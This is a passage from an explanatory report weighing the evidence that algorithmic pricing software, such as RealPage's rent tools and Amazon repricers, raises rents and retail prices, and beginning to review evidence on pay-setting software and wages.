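| All users after RealPage bought LRO | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| Users of one product with users of the other | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

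The paper's text gives 2.67 and 2.93 for the first two rows, but the difference does not change the conclusion. The results also hold when Calder-Wang and Kim treat all buildings run by one management company as having a single owner, which gives statistics of 2.14 and 2.21.

The margin is small. Calder-Wang and Kim based their standard errors on only 50 random resamples of the management companies, so the standard errors are themselves uncertain by about 10%. A statistic of 2.21 could just as well have been 2.0 or 2.5.

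They summarise their findings as coordination among users of the same product but not between users of different ones. The second claim reflects only an absence of evidence for such coordination. When they test whether users of each product gave a 10% weight to the profits of the other product's users, the statistic is 1.92, just short of significance.

The test also shows only which of two theories fits the data better, and both could be wrong. Calder-Wang and Kim list several ways in which software could set rents too high without anyone intending to coordinate. For example, if two neighbouring buildings raise their rents in the same week, few tenants leave either one, because the obvious alternative has also become more expensive. Software that learned from this would underestimate how sensitive tenants are to the rent of a single building. Rents would then look coordinated, and tenants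 would pay just as much. Fixing this software would take better statistics, whereas software that deliberately maximised joint profit would need a different objective. Without access to the code, Calder-Wang and Kim cannot tell which happened, and they draw no conclusion about whether anyone broke the law.

They also used the model to estimate how far non-adopters' rents were from the rents that would have been most profitable for them. Non-adopters' markups were 49% too high from 2009 to 2011, then 21% too low until 2015 and 29% too low from then until 2019. This implies that in Seattle the software lowered adopters' rents in 2009, when responsiveness lowered them more than coordination raised them, and raised rents in 2019, when both effects pushed them up. But the estimate for the last period looks too large. Since markups were about 31% of rent, a markup 29% too low would mean that non-adopters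 undercharged by about 9%, while the direct comparison with adopters found a gap of 2 to 3%. Some landlords may charge less for reasons other than being slow to adjust rents, such as keeping reliable tenants.

### How much coordination added to rents

The estimated difference between joint and separate markups grew from $13.60 a month in 2009 to $24.90 in 2019, or 1.4% of rent. Across submarkets in 2019, it was about $9 at the 25th percentile and $37 at the 75th.

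Six days after the date on their paper, Calder-Wang and Kim presented $53 as the main figure at a Federal Trade Commission conference. That is the difference in 2019 if all of RealPage's customers, including those using LRO, had coordinated fully. The test statistic for the merged company was only 1.48, which does not establish full coordination, so $25 is the better-supported estimate.

The paper's national total contains an arithmetic error. Multiplying $24.90 by 4.2 million apartments gives $105 million a month, as the paper states, but that is $1.26 billion a year, not $1.5 billion. The total also combines markups from 2019 with a count of apartments from 2023.

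Calder-Wang and Kim describe the $25 as a lower bound because it leaves out non-adopters, who probably raised their rents in response. But it could also be too high. If adopters stopped coordinating and cut their rents by 1.4%, the demand estimates imply that they would gain about 4% more tenants. Their average occupancy would rise from 92% to almost 96%, and some buildings would be full. A landlord with a nearly full building has little reason to keep cutting the rent, so rents would fall by less than $25.

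### Why the White House estimate was $70

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, published much larger figures in December 2024. It estimated that coordination cost tenants $3.8 billion in 2023. In buildings that used RealPage's products, the estimate was $70 a month, or 4% of rent. The Council assumed coordination rather than testing for it, citing an earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, so its figures are not independent evidence.

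The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* explains the method. The Council took two elasticities from the 2024 draft. If one building raises its rent by 1%, it loses 4.79% of its tenants. If all apartment buildings do so, they lose 1.93%. For landlords using the same software, the Council drew a straight line between these two numbers according to the software's share of apartments, *s*:

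*ε*(group) = 4.79 − *s* × (4.79 − 1.93).

The share of rent due to coordination is then

1 − [1 − 1/*ε*(group)] / [1 − 1/4.79].

The numerator converts the observed rent into a cost, and the denominator converts that cost into the rent a landlord would charge if it set prices independently. With a share of 22%, the group's elasticity is 4.16, and the result is 4%, or $70 on a rent of $1,750.

The straight line implies that many tenants move between apartment buildings. If a building loses 4.79% of its tenants when it alone raises its rent, but only 1.93% when all buildings do, then about 60% of the tenants who leave in the first case must be moving to another apartment building. Calder-Wang and Kim also estimate directly where tenants go, and in the 2026 version only 21% of them move to another building in the database. The ratio of 60 to 21 is almost the same as the ratio of $70 to $25.

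The Council's formula gives very different answers depending on these assumptions. All four rows use a rent of $1,750 and a share of 22%:

| Elasticity for one building | Elasticity for all buildings | Source of the second number | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.79 | 1.93 | 2024 draft | $70 |
| 3.26 | 1.30 | 2026 version | $118 |
| 4.79 | 3.78 | 79% of departing tenants leave the group | $22 |
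| 3.26 | 2.58 | 79% of departing tenants leave the group | $38 |

Updating the elasticities would therefore have widened the gap between the two estimates. Assuming that fewer tenants move between apartment buildings closes it.

The table also shows an apparent inconsistency within the 2026 version. If 79% of departing tenants leave the database, the elasticity for all its buildings together should be about 2.6, but Calder-Wang and Kim report 1.3. Differences between buildings could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. The $25 estimate comes from the detailed model that produced the 21% figure, so its accuracy depends on that figure.

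### When RealPage bought its main rival

In December 2017, RealPage bought LRO. If users of the same software coordinate, rents should have risen most where both products already had many customers, because the purchase could have combined two large groups of users into one.

Calder-Wang and Kim measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of sellers' squared percentage market shares, which ranges from near 0 for many tiny sellers to 10,000 for a monopoly. Apartment ownership is very dispersed, with an HHI below 80 in all ten cities. Counting all users of the same software as one owner raises Seattle's HHI to about 2,800, above the Justice Department's threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

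Across 666 submarkets, a larger predicted increase in the HHI was not associated with a larger change in rent or occupancy in the following year. This result is fairly precise. The two products had national shares of 17% and 13% in 2016, so the merger would raise the HHI by 2 × 17 × 13, or about 440 points. The estimates imply that an increase of that size changed average rents by between −0.25% and +0.10%. If all of RealPage's customers had begun to coordinate immediately, adopters' rents would have risen by about $28. Since a third of all apartments had the software, the average rent across all apartments would have risen by about 0.5%, which is well outside that range.

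So the purchase did not quickly lead to coordination between the two groups. Either users of the same software do not coordinate, or RealPage kept the products separate. RealPage says that neither product can access the other's database, and LRO covered about 1.5 million apartments in both 2017 and 2023, which suggests that few customers switched. We therefore cannot tell from the purchase whether landlords coordinated within each group.

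UC Berkeley School of Information's *Is Algorithmic Pricing Raising Your Rent?* used synthetic controls and also found no consistent effect of the merger. It did find that buildings with RealPage's software charged 23 cents more per square foot than similar buildings without it. That is $207 a month for a 900-square-foot apartment, eight times Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate. But this figure compares rent levels, so part of it may reflect lasting differences in quality that the researchers did not measure.

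### The objection that full buildings cannot compete

Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, argue that landlords have little to gain from coordinating. A building that raises its rent normally loses tenants to its rivals, but full rivals cannot take them, so the building can raise its rent without coordination. In the researchers' simulations, the difference between coordinated rents and rents set separately shrinks as buildings fill up. American apartments were 94.3% occupied in February 2026. Two of the four researchers have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

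This is mainly an argument about the size of the effect, and they cite Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of roughly 1.5% as consistent with it. They contrast that estimate with the 28% increase in margins at German gasoline stations, but this compares a change in rent with a change in margins. The $25 increase is about 4.5% of the implied markup of $550, while the largest gasoline effect was about 3% of the price.

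The average building has 194 apartments, and at 94.3% occupancy 11 of them are empty. If a neighbouring building raises its rent by 1.4%, about eight households leave, and by Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates only about two of them move to another large building. The remaining buildings easily have room for them. Capacity matters more when every building in a district is nearly full. Calder-Wang and Kim's demand model does not account for this, because it lets tenants choose buildings that have no vacancies, so their estimate may be somewhat too high for the tightest markets.

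Doane and colleagues also argue that sharing data on vacancies can lower rents. A landlord who does not know how full neighbouring buildings are charges one rent suited to average conditions, while one who knows can raise the rent when they are full and cut it when they have vacancies. Neighbouring landlords respond in the same way, and competition becomes more intense in the model presented in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026), the technical paper behind this argument. The model also predicts that better forecasts lower rents, because a landlord who is more certain about future demand has less reason to hold an apartment empty in the hope of a better offer.

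If these effects dominated, adopters should charge less and have fuller buildings where more of their neighbours use the same software. Calder-Wang and Kim found higher rents and emptier buildings in those places. Unless local costs or new construction explain that result, any competitive benefit of shared data was smaller than the effect of coordination.

### Could better information alone raise rents?

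The conduct test assumes that landlords know the demand for their apartments. But a landlord may not know whether a vacancy reflects a high rent or a slow month. If pooled data showed that the whole district was filling up, the landlord would raise the rent purely out of self-interest. If the software informed many landlords in this way, their rents could look coordinated.

Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to deal with this. They look for every marginal cost that could explain the observed rents if each landlord pursued its own profit with some possible set of information, without trying to find out what each landlord actually knew. If all of these costs are implausible, better information is not enough to explain the rents, and landlords must be holding them up by other means, such as the threat of a price war. If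 some of the costs are plausible, the rents fall in what they call a "gray zone". The abstract of this preliminary draft doesn't include the result for RealPage's customers. Until the results are out, one can infer from the original conduct test only that joint profit maximisation fits better than separate profit maximisation by well-informed landlords.

### RealPage's defence

RealPage argues that its recommendations are voluntary and that it often recommends lower rents. According to RealPage's *Revenue Management FAQs* (2022), accepting every recommendation may be a sign of using the software badly. After families displaced by Hurricane Harvey moved into Houston's apartments in 2017, many landlords voluntarily capped their rents.

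Neither point rules out coordination. If landlords accept nine recommendations in ten, the software can still have most of its intended effect. Software that maximised joint profit would also cut rents in a recession, though by less than competing landlords would. The Justice Department alleges that rejecting a recommendation was cumbersome. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' summary of the complaint, users had to give a business reason separately for each floor plan.

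Landlords' accounts are mixed. Boisseau (2025), in *Data debate*, interviewed a manager of about 4,000 apartments who had restricted automatic acceptance on legal advice and thought the feature made property managers lazy. A Florida developer had tried the software at one property and dropped it because the fee, about $3 per apartment per month, probably wiped out any benefit. If so, the benefit was much smaller than the revenue gain Calder-Wang and Kim found for 2015, though this is only one property.

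RealPage also explains that the software uses pooled rent data to estimate how sensitive tenants are to price. The software recommends a competitive rent if it estimates how many tenants a building would lose by raising its rent alone, and a coordinated rent if it estimates how many tenants all of RealPage's customers would lose by raising their rents together. Calder-Wang and Kim found no public information that shows which of these it estimates.

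The economist Joseph Harrington argues that a software company should want to recommend competitive rents, because inflated ones would put off new customers. But if coordinated rents become more profitable as more customers join, they would help the company keep the customers it already has.

### The settlements as a reverse test

If the software raised rents through coordination, removing the means to coordinate should lower them. In November 2025, RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement of the Justice Department's lawsuit, a deal that would stop landlords from using the software to follow each other's confidential data, as Rico (2025) reported. Calder-Wang and Kim list three of its main terms:

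- The software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage must remove features that limit rent decreases.
- RealPage may not discuss private data with customers at user meetings.

The law firm Patterson Belknap adds that RealPage may still feed its algorithm private data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. A monitor will check compliance, and RealPage admits no wrongdoing.

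The settlement is hard to use as an experiment because it applies to all of RealPage's customers at once. The only controls are landlords who never used the software, and they compete with those who did. The date of the change is also unclear, because tenants began suing in October 2022 and some landlords changed how they used the software well before the settlement. A comparison of rents just before and after November 2025 would miss any effect of the software that had already disappeared.

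The settlement's effect is also uncertain. In its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked the Justice Department to explain how the terms would actually limit the sharing of sensitive information. If year-old data are nearly as good as current data for estimating tenants' sensitivity to rent, the software could keep recommending much the same rents. Finding no change in rents after the settlement would then be weak evidence of whether landlords had coordinated.

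A separate deal with Greystar is more promising. Greystar is the largest apartment manager in the United States, with about 950,000 units in 2025. In November 2025 it agreed with California, North Carolina and other states to pay $7 million and stop using RealPage's software or similar products, the news site Common Dreams reported. Researchers could study other landlords who kept the software. If landlords had coordinated, those with many Greystar buildings nearby should have lowered their rents and filled more of their apartments relative to those with few. Neighbourhood costs are unlikely to have changed at the same moment, so this comparison would address the main weakness of the original penetration results. The researchers would need to check that Greystar stopped using the software and did not change its rents for other reasons.

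### City and state bans

Local bans are better suited to a comparison because they started in different places at different times:

| Place | Start of the ban |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | October 2024 |
| San Diego | June 2025 |
| New York State | December 2025 |
| California | January 2026 |
| Berkeley | January 2026 |

The city dates come from Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026). The state dates come from Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025) and Local Progress' *A Year of Local Action for Renters*. Seattle's council also passed a ban in June 2025, with a fine of $7,500 per use, according to Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against Rent Setting Software* (2025).

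Rent changes alone can't show what the bans did in these places. Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that asking rents rose 7.3% in a year in New York City and 16.9% in San Francisco, both of which have bans. But cities are more likely to ban the software when rents are already a problem, and New York has a large housing shortage. A ban's effect would also be much smaller than these increases. If ending coordination lowered adopters' rents by 1.4%, and a third of apartments had the software, average rents would fall by about 0.5%.

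A better test would compare rent increases at buildings that had used the software with those at other buildings in the same city, and then compare that difference between cities with and without a ban. Suppose that after a ban, rents rise by 3% at buildings that had used the software and by 4% at other buildings in the same city. In cities without a ban, they rise by 4.4% and 4%, respectively. The estimated effect of the ban is (3 − 4) − (4.4 − 4), or −1.4 percentage points. This method removes the effect of anything that changes all rents in a city equally, such as a boom in technology jobs.

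A single city would have too few adopting buildings to measure the effect, so researchers would need to combine several cities or use the statewide bans. Calder-Wang and Kim's annual estimates for the recovery had standard errors of about half a percent, with several thousand adopting buildings. Seattle had 573 in 2019. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of buildings, as it usually does, it would be 1.5 to 2% for Seattle alone, which is larger than the effect.

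The bans also test only part of pricing software's effect. The San Francisco Rent Board's *New law prohibits algorithmic devices used to set rents in San Francisco* explains that the city's ban covers only programs that analyse competitors' private data. Landlords can switch to a version that uses public listings. If LRO's users coordinated despite relying less on private data, as the conduct test suggests, such a ban might leave much of the coordination in place. A fall in rents after a ban would be good evidence that sharing private data had raised them, but unchanged rents would be harder to interpret.

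No study comparing buildings in this way appears to have been published yet. The statewide bans are less than a year old, and RealPage has challenged New York's in court, so landlords there may be waiting for the outcome before they change how they set rents.

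## Judging the evidence from retail

Retail has few clean before-and-after studies of pricing software. The largest sellers built their own software early. When Brown and MacKay began recording prices at five large American online retailers in April 2018, two of the five could already change a price within the hour, so the data contain no earlier period for comparison. These retailers also watch one another, so even if researchers knew when one had adopted the software, its competitors' prices would be a poor control.

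Researchers have mostly compared sellers that differ in how quickly they change prices, and used models to estimate what prices would otherwise have been. The main exception is a study of small merchants on Amazon who started using an outside vendor's repricing software. Prices fell at first, then rose in some markets where merchants changed to a different pricing rule.

### Fast and slow retailers

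The five retailers are Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, which Brown and MacKay label A to E without revealing which is which. They recorded the prices of seven brands of allergy medicine every hour for almost 18 months:

| Retailer | When it changes prices | Products with a price change on an average day | Price of identical products, relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any hour | 37% | |
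| B | Any hour | 9% | +7% |
| C | Daily, 3 to 6 am | 0.8% | +10% |
| D | Weekly, early Sunday | 2% | +28% |
| E | Weekly, early Sunday | 2.4% | +33% |

A test of whether the fast retailers react to the slow ones compares weeks in which D changed a product's price on Sunday with weeks in which it did not. In the three days after a change at D, retailer A made 0.8 more price changes for that product than its average of 5.7, and B made 0.3 more than its average of 0.9. Neither retailer had been changing prices more often just before D did, so a shared shock to costs or demand is an unlikely explanation.

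This is good evidence that fast retailers follow slow ones. It does not measure the effect of adopting the software, because no retailer adopts it during the study. The price gaps compare five companies, and retailer A could be cheapest for many reasons. Shipping costs are probably not the main reason. Brown and MacKay checked this by comparing packs that differ only in the number of tablets, which let them separate the part of the price that doesn't depend on quantity.

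### Why a slow seller raises its price

Brown and MacKay use a two-seller example, given here in dollars, to show how a slow seller reacts to a faster rival. Two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing to supply. A shop that charges *p* while the other charges *r* sells 10 × (10 − *p* + *r*) units a week. If both set their prices at the same time, each charges $10, sells 100 units and earns $1,000.

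Now one shop installs software that resets its price immediately after the other shop's weekly update:

1. The fast shop's most profitable reply to a price of *p* is (10 + *p*)/2. It replies to $10 with $10, and to $15 with $12.50.
2. The slow shop can predict this. If it cuts its price by $1, the fast shop cuts by 50 cents, so the cut attracts fewer customers than before. If it raises its price by $1, the fast shop follows by 50 cents, so it loses fewer customers.
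3. The slow shop's profit, allowing for the reply, is *p* × (150 − 5*p*). This is highest at $15.
4. The fast shop replies with $12.50.

The slow shop now sells 75 units and earns $1,125, while the fast shop sells 125 and earns $1,562.50. The fast shop, the adopter, charges less than the slow shop, but both prices have risen.

The slow shop has no reason to start a price war. If it cut its price to $14 and the other shop stayed at $12.50, it would earn $1,190. But the other shop's software would immediately cut that shop's price to $12, so the slow shop would earn only $1,120.

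If the slow shop bought equally fast software and both shops simply kept choosing their best price, both prices would fall back to $10. The slow shop is therefore better off staying slow, which may help explain why D and E still updated their prices only once a week.

The outcome is different if both shops commit to rules that depend on the other's price. Suppose each charges $10 plus a third of the other's price. Both prices settle at $15, the price a cartel would charge in this example, and neither shop can gain by changing its rule. Under other pairs of rules, prices never settle. In 2011, one Amazon bookseller priced a book about flies at 0.9983 times a rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%, and the book's price eventually reached nearly $24 million.

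### How large the effect could be

Brown and MacKay fitted a model of demand to the five retailers' relative prices and to market shares inferred from Google searches. They assumed all five have the same costs, and that D and E set prices first, then C, then B, then A. They then calculated what each would charge if all five set prices at the same time.

In the model, the average price is 5.2% higher when retailers change prices at their actual speeds than when they all set prices simultaneously. The increase is 10.1% at retailer B, 4.5% at A, and less than 2% at D and E. The retailers' combined profit is 9.6% higher, and consumers' gain from buying the products is 4.1% lower.

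The simulation also shows that speed explains little of the largest price gaps. With the retailers' actual speeds, D charges 28% more than A in the model, and E charges 32% more. If all five retailers set prices at the same time, those gaps would be 32% and 36%. D and E are expensive in the model mainly because many of their customers would not consider any of the other four retailers. That slow retailers charge about 30% more is therefore weak evidence that differences in speed raise prices.

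The 5.2% estimate depends heavily on the assumed order of moves, in which fast retailers respond before slow ones have sold much. In the data, the fast retailers took two to three days to respond. If the response takes three days of each week in the two-shop example, and sales are spread evenly, the prices are $12.35 and $11.18 instead of $15 and $12.50, so the increase is about half as large. But retailer D changes a typical price only about once every seven weeks, and a three-day delay matters much less over that period. An effect of a few per cent is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

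### A fast seller that makes threats

So far, the fast shop has only replied with whatever price is best for it at the time. In their 2025 model, Brown and MacKay let it commit to a rule for many weeks. The rule sets a target price for the slow shop, and if the slow shop charges anything else, the fast shop immediately undercuts it. The slow shop still cares only about this week's profit, which rules out collusion.

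In the two-shop example, the slow shop can always earn $1,125 by ignoring the target, so the fast shop must let it earn at least that much. Suppose also that some customers stop buying altogether once the two prices average more than $15. The fast shop then does best by charging about $13.40 and making the slow shop charge about $16.60. It earns about $1,770, compared with $1,500 if the two shops formed a cartel and split the profit equally. Brown and MacKay show that consumers can be worse off than under a cartel.

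The slow shop doesn't need to know about the software. In one version of the model, it tries slightly different prices and moves towards those that earn more. Whenever the slow shop tries a lower price, the software cuts the other shop's price too, so the slow shop learns that price cuts attract few customers.

The paper is theoretical and contains no estimates from market data. The closest real-world test it cites is by Byrne and colleagues (2025), who studied a gasoline retailer after a legal settlement took away its ability to see and match rivals' prices quickly. They found that unequal pricing speeds raised prices.

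### Amazon's alleged on-off algorithm

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of using its speed to keep prices high. The complaint, as Brown and MacKay quote it, cites Amazon's estimate that it can detect price changes for thousands of popular products almost anywhere online within hours.

The complaint also describes an algorithm code-named Project Nessie. The FTC alleges that Amazon used it to find products for which other retailers would follow a price increase, raised its own price, and kept the higher price once they followed. The FTC alleges that Amazon gained more than $1 billion this way. It also alleges that Amazon turned the algorithm off during its Prime Day sale and the holiday season, when it expected more scrutiny, and turned it back on afterwards.

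Amazon says that the FTC mischaracterises the tool, that it was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that the company stopped using it years ago. The FTC's claims remain allegations unless a court upholds them. The court had scheduled the trial for February 2027.

If the allegation is true, Amazon's records would be unusually valuable to researchers, because the same seller would have started and stopped using the same algorithm several times. Simply comparing prices with the algorithm on and off would still be misleading, since retailers cut many prices for Prime Day and the holidays anyway. Researchers would do better to compare products that the algorithm targeted with similar products that it did not, and measure how the price difference changed each time Amazon turned the algorithm on or off. They could not use other retailers' prices for the targeted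 products as controls, because those retailers may have followed Amazon's increases.

### Merchants who switch on a repricer

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Leon Musolff compares the same Amazon merchants before and after they activated repricing software. Most of these merchants compete to sell identical products, and Amazon picks one offer at a time for the Buy Box, the part of the page with the main purchase button. A merchant can lose more than half of its Buy Box demand if a competitor cuts its price by 1%.

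The study covers 27,314 offers and controls for lasting differences between offers and for anything that changed all prices on a given day. These are the changes relative to three days before activation. The first two columns are changes in the logarithm of price, multiplied by 100, which are close to percentages:

| Days since activation | Merchant's own price | Lowest price for the product | Share of time in the Buy Box |
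|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 | +0.1 | +5.7 points |
| 15 | −12.7 | −4.6 | +11.3 points |
| 30 | −14.7 | −6.5 | +9.5 points |
| 60 | −16.7 | −9.7 | +9.1 points |

This study avoids the spillover problem because the lowest price for the product includes rivals' reactions. The Buy Box price fell almost as much as the lowest price, so buyers paid less.

The merchants' own prices were flat in the two weeks before activation. This rules out an existing steady decline, but a merchant might switch on the software because it has just decided to clear its stock. Merchants also often activated the software for many offers at once, while the standard errors treat each offer as independent, so the estimates are less precise than they look. Musolff repeated the analysis with Sun and Abraham's estimator for staggered adoption and got similar results, although this check tracked day-by-day changes for only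 about the first week because of its computing demands.

Merchants also reported their sales and costs for 4,035 offers. Prices on these offers fell much less, and the fall was not statistically significant. Sales and profits on them appear to have declined after the merchants activated the software. Musolff warns that merchants who report their costs are probably more sophisticated than most. These findings therefore do not overturn the main result, but they suggest that the effect depends on how merchants use the software.

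### When undercutting gives way to resetting

The Sling quotes Amazon repricers that promise to "avoid price wars". One method is a resetting rule, which interrupts undercutting by raising the price to a high level in the hope that rivals will follow.

Musolff also compares merchants before and after they switched to such a rule, in markets with two to five competitive offers. The merchants' highest prices rose by about 13% at once. Competitors' highest prices did not change at first, but were about 3% higher after 60 days and 8% higher after 90. The lowest price for the product was also about 8% higher after 90 days, and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. The lowest price had already risen by about 2% in the two months before the switch, so a small part of the increase may have had another cause.

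The two estimates come from different sets of offers, and Musolff found that resetting had weaker and less consistent effects on market prices in crowded markets. If both effects applied to the same market, they would almost cancel out, because a 9.7% fall followed by an 11.4% rise leaves the price about 0.6% above its starting level (0.903 × 1.114 ≈ 1.006).

Musolff's model suggests how far prices could rise if resetting spread. It has two sellers in each market, and all buyers choose the cheaper one. Two undercutters drive the price down to cost, and so do two resetters. One of each produces a cycle in which the price averages what a monopolist would charge. If a share *β* of sellers undercut, the rest reset, and they meet at random, then

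average price = [1 − 2*β*(1 − *β*)] × cost + 2*β*(1 − *β*) × monopoly price.

With a cost of $10 and a monopoly price of $20, the average price is $11.80 if 90% of sellers undercut and $15 if half do. A study that ended while nearly everyone was undercutting would miss the increase from $11.80 to $15.

In markets with many sellers, the danger is probably smaller than the model implies. If several sellers undercut, they keep cutting prices in response to one another, and no single seller can restart the cycle by raising its own price. Cycles were still rare in Musolff's data, even though every product in the sample had at least one merchant using the software.

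### Why the effect differs between markets

*Algorithms in the Marketplace* (Wieting and Sapi, 2021; later version with Philip Hanspach) studied about 2,800 popular products over two months on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. It compared Buy Box prices according to which kinds of sellers were present, rather than following the same sellers before and after they adopted pricing algorithms.

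Prices were especially high where two algorithmic sellers competed and the total number of sellers was moderate. Algorithmic sellers lowered the price when they had many competitors or none. Wieting and Sapi attribute the reduction where there were no competitors to product managers having too many items to price each one well by hand.

The lower prices where an algorithmic seller has no competitors could reflect better pricing decisions, and the higher prices where two algorithmic sellers compete could reflect weaker competition. But algorithmic sellers choose which products to stock. If two of them choose the same products because margins are high, prices for those products would be high even if the software had no effect.

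The effect of algorithms on prices may also depend on how much buyers search. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman) simulates two sellers whose algorithms learn what to charge and how much to bid for advertising. When searching takes buyers no effort, the algorithms raise prices about 60% of the way from the competitive level to the collusive one. When searching is hard, most buyers look only at the top of the page, so competing sellers bid heavily for that position and pass the expense on to buyers. Algorithms that learn to bid less can therefore end up charging less than the competitive price.

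The correlation in the Amazon study fits this, but it comes from comparing different products, with controls for broad categories. The study estimated how far buyers look down the page from how sales change with a product's position. It counted a seller as algorithmic if the correlation between the seller's price and the market average was at least 0.3, which flagged 31% of sellers. That threshold is low, because at a correlation of 0.3 the market average accounts for only 9% of the variation in the seller's price.

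### Electronic shelf labels

Supermarkets can change prices on electronic shelf labels without replacing paper tags. Lawmakers in Rhode Island and Maine have introduced bills to limit the labels, Newsday reported, and an Arizona legislator has proposed a ban. Chains usually install the labels store by store, so researchers have the staggered adoption dates that online retail lacks.

UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* (2025) describes a study of 114 stores in four states that installed the labels between October 2022 and mid-2024. Robert Sanders, Ioannis Stamatopoulos and Robert Bray looked for surges in more than 180 million product-level observations. About one product in 20,000 had a surge before installation, and the share rose afterwards by 0.0006 percentage points, or about one more product in 170,000.

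According to Coupons in the News' *Nothing to Fear Here* (2025), the stores belong to the Schnucks chain, where about 4.5% of prices change on a given day. The labels barely affected that share either.

The study gives convincing evidence about surges at this chain, but little about the level of prices. Stamatopoulos told Packaging Insights that a surge is a price increase that lasts no more than seven days and ends with a price cut. A permanent increase of 2% would not count as a surge.

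The researchers found that the chain generally changes prices in all its stores together, so a comparison of stores with and without the labels might also miss such an increase. The labels also only display prices. They make frequent repricing cheaper, but a store can install them and go on setting prices as before.

The labels had more effect where stores used them to mark down food close to its expiry date. *The Effects of Menu Costs on Retail Performance* examines an international grocer that adopted them in 2015. The grocer's gross margins and sales volume rose, while the average price per unit sold fell. Most of the margin gain came from goods with a short shelf life. The lower average price does not show that each product became cheaper, since customers may have bought more of the marked-down items.

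McCombs School of Business' *Digital Labels Can Help Grocers Waste Less Food* describes a study of two European chains as they installed digital labels, one of them for 940 perishable products in Britain. The study covers responsive pricing when demand is weak. Stamatopoulos, a co-author, says dynamic pricing leaves both shoppers and stores better off and reduces food waste.

### Price levels, speed and dispersion

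Retail evidence does not support a single figure for the effect of pricing algorithms on price levels. The best before-and-after estimate is that market prices fall by about 10% within two months of a merchant switching on a repricer. The same study finds that prices rise by a similar amount where merchants adopt resetting rules and face few competitors. The 5.2% increase at large retailers comes from a simulation, so it should not be averaged with these measured estimates.

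The evidence on speed is stronger. The number of different prices Musolff's merchants charged rose by about 60% on the day they activated the software, and was still about 20% higher two months later. But cheaper repricing doesn't always have this effect. In the shelf-label study, Schnucks changed its prices about as often as before.

Greater speed widened the gap between a merchant's highest and lowest price on the same day by only 1% of the price after two months, although resetting rules can produce much larger swings. Price differences between retailers are far bigger, but in Brown and MacKay's own simulation, the retailers' customers account for most of the largest gaps. Faster software could raise every retailer's price while leaving the gaps between them almost unchanged, so price dispersion is a poor guide to how much the software costs buyers.

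## Measuring the effect of pay-setting software on wages

A firm that uses software to set pay is buying labor, so weaker competition between employers lowers wages, unlike weaker competition between sellers, which raises prices.

There is much less evidence on wages than on prices. The studies of gasoline, rents and Amazon merchants cover thousands of stations, buildings or offers before and after adoption. The wage evidence consists of one good study of a tool that shows employers what others pay, and a handful of studies of drivers and delivery workers on single platforms. No published study appears to have tracked wages across a whole labour market as its employers adopted pay-setting software.

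### The markdown

The markdown is the gap between what a worker adds to the employer's revenue and what the employer pays. It exists because an employer that pays slightly less than its rivals does not lose all its workers. Suppose each worker adds *v* = $24 an hour, and an employer that cuts its wage by 1% ends up with *ε* = 3% fewer workers. The most profitable wage is

wage = *v* × *ε* / (1 + *ε*),

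or $18, which leaves a markdown of $6.

Now suppose a third of the workers who leave over pay go to employers with the same software, and the software sets wages to maximise those employers' joint profit. If these employers all cut pay by 1%, they lose only 2% of their workers. The most profitable wage falls to $16 and the markdown grows to $8.

Data on quantities help less in studying wages than in studying rents. Landlords who coordinate have more vacancies, which distinguishes coordination from strong demand. Coordination among employers lowers both wages and employment, but so do weak product sales and software that does part of the work. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what workers contribute, which few employers measure.

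The markdown can grow even when pay rises. If a worker's contribution rises from $24 to $30 and the wage from $18 to $20, the markdown grows from $6 to $10.

### Showing employers what others pay

*What's My Employee Worth?* (Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia, 2022) studies a salary benchmark offered by the largest US payroll company. An employer types in a job title and sees what other employers pay for that job, with the median base salary displayed most prominently. Managers still choose the salary, though they may take the median as a recommendation.

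The study covers 586 employers that gained access between December 2015 and January 2020. Most had not asked for the tool. An account manager brought it up on a call, and the price was negligible, so the timing was fairly arbitrary. The researchers made two difference-in-differences comparisons of new hires' pay, using data from January 2017 to March 2020. One compares jobs that an employer looked up with jobs at the same employer that it did not. The other compares them with jobs at 1,419 similar employers that never had the tool. An asterisk marks an estimate that differs from zero at the 5% level:

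| Outcome for new hires | Compared with other jobs at the same employer | Compared with employers without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of pay from the market median | −5.0 points* | −6.2 points* |
| Average pay | −0.2% | +1.7% |
| Average pay, low-skill jobs | +5.0%* | +6.7%* |
| Average pay, high-skill jobs | −2.9% | −1.6% |
| Still employed after a year, low-skill jobs | +6.6 points | +6.8 points* |

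The evidence that pay moved towards the median is strong. Before employers had the tool, new salaries were on average 19.8% above or below the median for the job. That distance was stable until employers gained access, then dropped within a quarter. Another test makes it less likely that the drop occurred because employers looked up jobs whose pay they already planned to change. When some large firms abruptly raised pay for one job by at least 10%, the benchmark jumped. Employers that had looked up that job moved to the new benchmark much faster than those that had not.

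The results for average pay are less certain. In the comparison with employers that lacked the tool, the reported p-value implies a 95% range of about −1.6% to +5%, so average pay could have fallen slightly. The increase in low-skill pay is estimated from 1,947 hires at 87 employers. The standard errors treat hires at the same employer as largely independent, which probably makes the increase look more certain than it is.

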